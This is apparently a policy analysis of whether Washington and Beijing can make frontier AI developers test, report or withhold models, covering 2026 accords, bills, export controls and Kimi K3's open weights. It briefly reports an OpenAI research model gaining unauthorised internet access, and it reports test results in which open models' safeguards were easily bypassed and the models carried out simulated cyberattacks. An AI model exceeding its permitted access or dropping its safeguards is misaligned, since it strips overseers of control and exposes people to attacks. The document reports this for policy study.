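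Trump compared the document to a constitution and called it "morally binding", which concedes that it is not legally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the terms as telling the companies to police themselves. The accord does refer vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president, JD Vance, said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

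The accord had no deadlines until December, when a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed them with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

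As with the Seoul commitments, a deadline lets outsiders see which companies have missed it. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has an auditor. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on 31 December and receive its report in 2028. Companies also hire their own auditors. Without a legal duty to publish the findings or act on them, a company might change nothing after a critical report.

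The task force has been firmer about incidents. When it began work in October on a 120-day timetable, it told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Such reports would contain the information that the channel with China needs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, so the reports would go to someone senior enough to act on them. A company that did not report an incident would risk the administration's anger but would not break any law that the task force enforces.

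The government's anger may matter a good deal to a large developer, which sells to federal agencies, depends on chips whose trade the government controls, and may need official help with data centres or a merger. Such a developer has reasons to agree to a "voluntary" request. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say that a bill requiring approval for each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, Washington has more control in practice than its order suggests. But informal control works only while the White House cares more about safety than about whatever else it wants from the same companies, and a developer that doesn't need its favour can ignore its requests.

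### The bills before Congress

Congress could make these requests mandatory. By early December 2026 it had several detailed plans before it but had passed none.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft therefore lost the support of some people who wanted to keep state laws and others who wanted a stronger federal law.

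The FRONTIER Act followed in July as H.R. 9925. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Obernolte led the original version with Trahan but has not formally joined her revised version.

In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of the terms. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz had already cancelled one committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

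Two stronger plans appeared in the first week of December. The MONITOR Act, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

| Plan | Who would test models | Power to stop a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | In dispute | Government could block models it judged unsafe; companies could appeal to a federal court | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
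| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | No Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before each release | Introduced by a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Commerce secretary could block a release or issue emergency orders to halt | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

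All four are aimed at the most advanced models, so each would need a workable way to identify them. A compute threshold could miss a small, capable model. A threshold based on ability, like the classified test in Trump's order, would reflect the danger more closely, but a developer might not know whether it was covered until it had trained the model.

The SAFE AI Act would cover even models that a company keeps to itself. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which matters because the incidents at OpenAI involved models still under development. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully involved in its research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The main weakness they identify is that most of the measures would take effect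 only after 18 months.

A more immediate problem is that bills not passed before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, can reintroduce them, but Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which would require the support of many Republicans.

### When developers asked to slow down

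In September 2026 the developers themselves provided an unusual test of how much control the government wanted.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,171 signatories by July and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one.

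Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). On the morning of Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that the industry must pace its development of frontier models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the replies. Within about an hour, Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve. By the evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, had said that the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

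The first stage of Amodei's plan, which each company could carry out alone, was to give independent evaluators offices, badges and laptops inside the company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In the next stage, companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

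The last stage involved China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the agreements Amodei thought possible, from easiest to hardest. Governments might ban narrow, plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. They might agree to test models before release. A "speed limit" on systems that improve themselves would be the hardest to agree on. Amodei accepted that democracies could slow down only as much as their companies' lead over China allowed.

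Trump rejected the proposed slowdown within two days. He told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering". Both governments rejected a proposal from the companies most likely to cause AI risks, but later that month they agreed to discuss those risks.

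Antitrust law was also an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. A promise by rival companies to delay better products could look like such an agreement, and good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that it could bar engineers from bidding against one another on price because cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court held that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous. AI companies might fare better with a narrow agreement on testing methods than with a cap on how fast their models improve. Congress could exempt them, but it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, note that some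 people think the president could instead use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

Antitrust law does not stop a company from pausing by itself. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety, and the company had already acted without either. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what changed afterwards, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training. OpenAI signed the White House accord during the second pause.

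Both pauses were short, and the second was a response to a specific failure. They were more like an airline grounding its planes after a fault than the slowdown Amodei had in mind. No federal law required OpenAI to stop or barred it from starting again the next morning. A competitor could have used those eleven days to catch up, which is why the employees had asked for a way to slow all developers at once.

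David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their call was a bid to capture their regulators or an election-season stunt. The suspicion is reasonable, since the midterm elections were 51 days away and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's best hope of avoiding a crackdown on worse terms. Endorsing an essay also commits a chief executive to less than endorsing a statute. But Sacks's challenge does not address the companies' argument that a pause by one of them mainly helps the others.

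The episode only partly fits this scenario, in which governments agree and developers will not or need not follow. Here several of the leading developers asked for limits, and the government, which would have had to enforce them, refused. Weak domestic control still mattered, because a company that wants to slow down needs some assurance that its rivals will too. Leicht argues that if even one major developer did not slow down, the risk would be almost as great as before. The government is the obvious body to prevent that, but at the time it had no statute for doing so and did not want to.

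### Unable or unwilling

The argument that the administration lacks the will to control AI developers starts with its own choices. It cancelled a reporting requirement it had inherited. It shortened the proposed testing period from 90 days to 30, made testing optional, and stated in the order that it should not be read as authorising more. It then turned down companies that asked for tougher oversight. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 55 per cent of Americans said slowing AI development would be good, so public opinion was not the obstacle.

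The industry's political influence may explain some of this. According to The Straits Times, people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the largest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million. But donations cannot be the whole explanation, because Trump refused to slow down when OpenAI was asking him to.

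Washington also controls the same industry more tightly where it wants to. For years it has restricted which chips Nvidia may sell to China, which has cost the company billions of dollars.

Even over chips, Washington's control has limits. In the first week of December, members of Congress from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and officials have spent years trying to track them. It is harder to find out what a model can do, or whether a company is training one faster than it promised.

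The argument that Washington lacks capacity is strongest here. Singer describes the science of verifying companies' claims about their models as "nascent", and nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Models have behaved in ways that surprised even their developers. A president who changed course would still have no law under which to block a release, and under *Medellín* an agreement with Xi would not supply one.

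On balance, the evidence suggests that the first problem is a lack of will to regulate, at least in the White House. This partly explains the lack of capacity, because a government that does not intend to regulate has little reason to pass statutes, hire inspectors or pay for research on verification. Many members of Congress do want to regulate, but to pass a law they need either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

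An agreement with China could make the president more willing to slow American developers down, since the usual argument against doing so is that China would catch up. But Washington would have to believe that Chinese developers were also under control, and a statement of shared principles would give it little reason to believe that.

If Washington decided to control developers, some controls would take longer than others. A willing president could probably restore mandatory reporting under the Defense Production Act within months, subject to a challenge in court, which would help the incident channel most. The power to block a dangerous model would have to come from Congress. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in the middle of 2027, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would begin around the end of 2028, a few weeks before Trump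 leaves office.

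## What Beijing can require of Chinese developers

China's legislature does not reject the leadership's bills, and its courts do not strike them down. Regulators have also acted against powerful companies. In November 2020 they halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before its shares were due to trade and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, the country's most famous businessman, had criticised them in a speech. Many people therefore assume that Beijing has none of Washington's difficulties and could easily make a developer such as DeepSeek run a safety test.

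Beijing could probably require Chinese developers to test their models, if it wanted to and knew which test to ask for. But China's rules so far mostly cover the output the Chinese public sees from AI products, with little on what a model can do before anyone outside the company uses it.

### What the written rules cover

Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies three regulations as the most important: the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" (media that AI has generated or altered), and the 2023 rules on generative AI, then in draft. Controlling information was a central goal of all three. Under the recommendation and deep synthesis rules, a company whose service can sway public opinion must file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

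The Interim Measures, the final rules on generative AI, took effect in August 2023 and are stricter. A company must pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public, a requirement that MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline of Chinese policy, calls a de facto licence. The company carries out the assessment itself and submits it through the CAC's provincial office. The national standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of state power to discrimination. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.

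This review can delay a product for months. Baidu, the search company, announced its chatbot ERNIE Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services.

However, the Interim Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model, let its engineers use it for a year and sell access in Brazil without passing the assessment. OpenAI's accidents in the summer of 2026 involved models in internal use, and the assessment would not have covered a similar Chinese model.

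The assessment's content leaves another gap. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Interim Measures apply to both open and closed models but put less emphasis on testing advanced systems for emergent behaviours, which nobody designed. A model could answer all 2,000 assessment questions acceptably and still be able to break into a bank's computer systems. It is also unclear whether posting weights on an American website counts as offering a service in China, though a company that builds a Chinese chatbot on those weights does need approval.

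The amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, has an article on AI that directs the state to support innovation and strengthen ethics and security supervision. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the article sets no detailed duties for companies. The legislature put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft. Ethics rules that ten agencies issued in April 2026 come closest to covering research itself, but Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes institutions as mainly responsible for reviewing their own work.

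The rules on humanlike AI, which cover services that imitate human personalities for sustained emotional interaction, had a quicker effect. They came into force on 15 July 2026. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba told users they would switch off custom agents in their chatbots by that date. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested at losing their conversations.

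| Rule | Training | Internal use | Public services in China | Models released abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing, 2021–22 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Only the data behind public services | No | Yes, with an assessment before launch | No |
| AI ethics rules, 2026 | Yes, mainly by self-review | Only as part of research | Only at the research stage | No specific duty |
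| Humanlike AI rules, 2026 | Not directly | No | Yes | No |
| Draft export controls, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes, with large exceptions |

China also imposes a general duty to report accidents, which could supply the incident channel with information. Since November 2025, organisations that run networks in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour if they operate critical infrastructure. A Chinese hospital group would have to report an AI agent that seriously disrupted its systems. It is less clear whether the laboratory that lost control of the agent would have to report it if the laboratory's own network was unharmed.

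Chinese officials have previously punished a company for not telling them about a security flaw. In late 2021, Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used on millions of servers, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry learned of the flaw from someone else about two weeks later and suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, a mild penalty for a company of that size.

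### Levers outside the AI rules

Officials can also put pressure on developers through ownership, money, chips and people. The best-documented case is Manus, an AI agent that became famous in the spring of 2025. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, describes how the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, and Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. Even though Manus had moved to Singapore, the state planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase in April 2026 and told the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced it was independent again.

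Travel restrictions put pressure on individuals. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely.

The Communist Party has branches inside most large private companies, and the state sometimes buys a small stake that carries special rights. In 2021 a state-backed firm took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and one of the three seats on its board. A director can ask questions that a regulator might not think of, but one director probably does not know what a new model can do.

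State money also gives officials influence, although they do not all want the same thing. In March 2025, funds tied to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu each invested in Zhipu. A city that has put hundreds of millions of yuan into a developer has little reason to delay its products. The strongest developers can also raise money elsewhere. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

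The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A month earlier, it had reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, ran into persistent technical failures and went back to Nvidia's. Developers can also rent computing power abroad. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese actors use the cloud to get around American chip controls. When they train models this way, they use machines that Beijing does not control.

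In most of these cases, officials stopped something they could easily see, such as a sale, a trip or an order for chips. Making a laboratory test its own model for dangerous abilities, and withhold the model if it finds any, is a different task. The Huawei episode suggests that political pressure is less effective when the difficulty is technical.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. An addition to the list in 2020 covered the kind of recommendation technology that TikTok uses, which gave Beijing a say over the app's sale.

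Under the proposed thresholds that Rong sets out, a large model would need a licence if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Biden's reporting rule used the same number of operations. Agents would need a licence if, for example, they could break a job into at least 20 steps with specified levels of accuracy and success. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure and core government work. It would also ban exports of technology for automatically writing and altering malicious code.

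Most business abroad would continue as before. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the controls apply when restricted technology itself leaves China. A Chinese developer needs no licence when a German company uses its model through an app or a software interface, because the model stays in China, but it does need one to install a restricted model on the German company's own servers.

The draft's exceptions for open-source releases matter most here, because Chinese developers publish many of their models and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that wanted to publish restricted technology would automatically receive a licence, a process the spokesperson described as more or less "report and export". Technology that is already public would be exempt.

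Rong lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as models with more than 2 trillion parameters. The exemption for public technology covers the published versions of the first two but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the world's top ten, and it falls outside the controls because DeepSeek has published its weights. The controls are therefore tightest on a model whose developer can still switch it off. That makes sense if the main aim is to prevent more sales like that of Manus, but much less if it is to keep dangerous models from spreading.

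A temporary version is already in force. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is listed. They must state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price on the registration form, which is hard to do for a file that anyone in the world can download. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and can now publish their models and license them overseas, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The account reported this six days after the announcement, which is enough time to check a form but hardly enough to test a frontier model.

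Registration could still become the basis for stronger control. It gives officials some notice of what a developer plans to send abroad, and they could later make the automatic licence depend on a safety test. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times opinion column, interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, even though it isn't doing so now.

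Officials seemed less certain of this in the summer. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July they talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West’s access* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the commerce ministry asked the companies whether and how they could stop foreigners from downloading weights. The ministry would have had less need to ask "whether" if it already had a method, but regulators often consult companies before writing a rule, so the question does not prove that it had none.

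### The dispute over copying American models

American officials accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by distillation. A developer sends a stronger model huge numbers of prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them. This is much cheaper than learning to produce equally good answers from scratch. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

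In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web.

Beijing does not seem to accept that distillation is something it should stop. Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in July talks with the Americans. Beijing has an obvious reason to tolerate distillation, which helps Chinese companies catch up. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, although two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The dispute is therefore good evidence of what Beijing wants, but not of what it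 could enforce.

If Beijing did decide to stop distillation, it would have some legal basis. The Interim Measures require the companies behind public chatbots to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. Officials would have to decide whether answers obtained in breach of an American company's terms count as unlawful, and then find them. A developer can buy access through resellers in other countries, and once the answers are in a training set they look much like any other text. Anthropic has records of every exchange with Claude and still could not prevent the copying. If Beijing promised to end distillation and some continued, that alone would not show bad faith.

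The October draft also does not control access to models through software interfaces, so a foreign company could use that access to copy a closed Chinese model by distillation. Beijing apparently would rather accept that risk than lose overseas customers.

### "Fearmongering"

Parts of the Chinese government have acknowledged the dangers of AI, although the foreign ministry described the American developers' call for a slower pace as "fearmongering". The AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk, and in October the commerce ministry justified its draft partly by the need to keep AI under human control.

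Beijing had other reasons to reject Amodei's proposal, since it would have left China in second place. The foreign ministry does not regulate developers, and its spokespeople mainly answer foreign criticism.

Still, the dismissal fits China's economic plans. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the "AI+" plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025 calls for more capable models, more computing power and a larger open-source ecosystem. It projects an "intelligent economy" by 2035. A government pursuing those goals would need a strong reason to slow its developers down. Beijing did not try to do so in September, so the episode cannot show whether it would have succeeded.

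### A matter of priorities or of reach

On one reading, China is a strong state that has chosen growth and openness. The Interim Measures offer some evidence for this, because the CAC relaxed their terms after the first draft. The draft of April 2023 required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, and it did not exempt companies that do not serve the Chinese public. Three months later, the final version required only effective steps to improve the data and included the exemption. The automatic licence for open-source releases looks like a similar choice, since the commerce ministry presents it as support for innovation. The research firm Trivium China describes Beijing as trying to balance the competitiveness of its models against security risks.

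Beijing may instead lack the people, the tests and the reach to do much more. Self-review and self-registration save officials from judging the technology themselves, which helps if few of them can do so. China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities and laboratories rather than an agency with its own large staff of testers. The threshold based on the world's ten most capable models would also need an agreed ranking, and rankings change with every major release.

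Provincial officials might be lenient about technology exports even if Beijing wanted them to be strict. According to Geopolitechs, companies that want to export a restricted technology apply to the commerce department of their province. Alibaba and DeepSeek are both based in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang, so Zhejiang officials would handle applications from two of the companies that matter most to the local economy.

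Even the rules that seem to show central power were developed in a less centralised way. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces them to mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at the technology companies, who argued over details after the Communist Party's worries about online content started the process. A government without enough expertise of its own might obtain it this way. The process also lets developers influence a rule before it applies to them, as American companies can.

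Both readings are partly right, but they explain different gaps. Beijing doesn't require developers to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, mainly because of its priorities. It can undo a sale to Meta and get ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw popular features by a deadline, so it could order the same companies to hand over a model. Lack of capacity matters more once officials have the model and must decide whether it is dangerous and whether it is the company's best. The content review is a poor guide to how well they would manage, because they can judge a chatbot's answer about Tiananmen Square as soon as they read it, while assessing a model's ability to design a pathogen takes specialists and weeks of work, and a developer might hide that ability.

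Beijing could probably issue a testing rule much sooner than Washington. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China took four months to bring its Interim Measures on generative AI from first draft into force. A promise by Xi to test frontier models before release could become a legal duty within months, without a vote that a rival party might block. To enforce it, Beijing would have to recruit testers, many of whom now work for the companies they would test, and give them authority over provincial officials. The rule would also have to cover the publication of weights as well as chatbots, because DeepSeek or Moonshot could otherwise comply in China and post an untested model for the rest of the world.

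## Kimi K3 and the limits of control over released weights

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. During those eleven days, people could use K3 only through Moonshot's service, and the company could have changed it, restricted it or switched it off. Since then, anyone with enough computing power has been able to run a copy without telling Moonshot or the Chinese or US government.

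### From announcement to use

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), so they would fit on a portable hard drive. Running the model is much harder, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models (Commey, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). A small hospital could therefore download K3 but lack the hardware to run it.

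K3 came close to the best closed models on general office work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark and came second to Claude Fable 5 on another. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot was turning away.

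On the day of the release, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, mostly at Moonshot's own price. The American chip maker NVIDIA also lists the model on its developer platform, on a page titled *Kimi-K3*.

The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model without paying a fee, subject to a few conditions. A business that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally. The licence's only safety requirement is that users obey the law.

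The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot can therefore demand a contract from most of the large hosts, and Beijing could in principle require that contract to include safety terms, such as a duty to report misuse. Criminals would ignore such terms, and even respectable users might ignore them. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, yet the Chinese military allegedly used them.

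### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined K3's hacking abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the weights were released.

One test gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measured how far they could turn each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, which the leading models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

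In the other test, models had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten runs. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone gives it initial access.

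These results put K3 well behind the frontier in hacking, but open models have been catching up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models before K3 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders now have roughly four to seven months to fix the weaknesses a new closed model can exploit before anyone can download an open model with similar abilities.

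K3 soon lost its lead to GLM-5.3, which Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced in August and which CAISI judged the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, but the security firm Irregular was also impressed by GLM-5.3's abilities. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

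### How widely people use Chinese open models

Nobody has a full count of the people and companies using these models, but there are partial measures. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may use more Chinese models than businesses in general do, but its figures leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machines.

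Two House committees investigated the use of Chinese AI models by a few American companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. A government that asked Alibaba for a list of its customers might therefore find neither company on it.

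### What changes once the weights are public

AISI explains that once the weights are public, the developer can never again monitor, repair or withdraw the model. If Moonshot discovered a dangerous ability in K3, it could release a corrected version, but the July version would still work, and the people most interested in that ability would have the most reason to keep the old one.

CAISI notes that determined users running the model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training, and warn that standard tests often miss such damage.

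Officials can give an order to Moonshot directly, but they would have to find K3's downstream users before giving them the same order. These users do not register with anyone, and the model changes as it passes between them. The chairs of the two House committees describe how someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)).

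### The levers that remain

Washington and Beijing may both want to keep a dangerous open-weight model out of criminals' hands, but only testing before release could keep it from everyone, and only if officials can act on the results. The testers published their findings on K3 in time, but Moonshot still released the weights on schedule because neither institute had the power to delay it.

Zhipu did delay GLM-5.3, saying it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and Zhipu then published the weights under a standard permissive licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). A developer can evidently tolerate a short delay, but Zhipu itself decided how long to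 wait and what counted as passing.

A test in July also cannot establish what the same weights will be able to do with next year's tools. A model becomes more capable when someone connects it to a better harness, the software that lets it run code and work through a task alone. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher whom Hall interviewed, thinks much of the danger comes from the harness.

Hosting sites can take down weights that are already public. This makes a model harder to find for casual users, who are also the least likely to remove its safeguards, but people who already have copies can still share them directly. US–China cooperation would help because Hugging Face is American and its main Chinese counterpart, ModelScope, belongs to Alibaba. If only one site removed K3, users could download it from the other. The sites could recognise the original files automatically, but would struggle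 to identify thousands of modified versions under other names.

Cloud providers have more power over very large models. Few people own 64 accelerators, so most users of K3 have to rent them or buy access from a company that hosts the model. A provider can check customers' identities, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It would have less power over GLM-5.3, which has about a ninth as many parameters as K3 (320 billion), and very little over a compressed model that runs on a laptop. Close monitoring would also expose the private data of customers who chose an open model to protect it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes building checks into the chips instead, but chips already in use do not have them.

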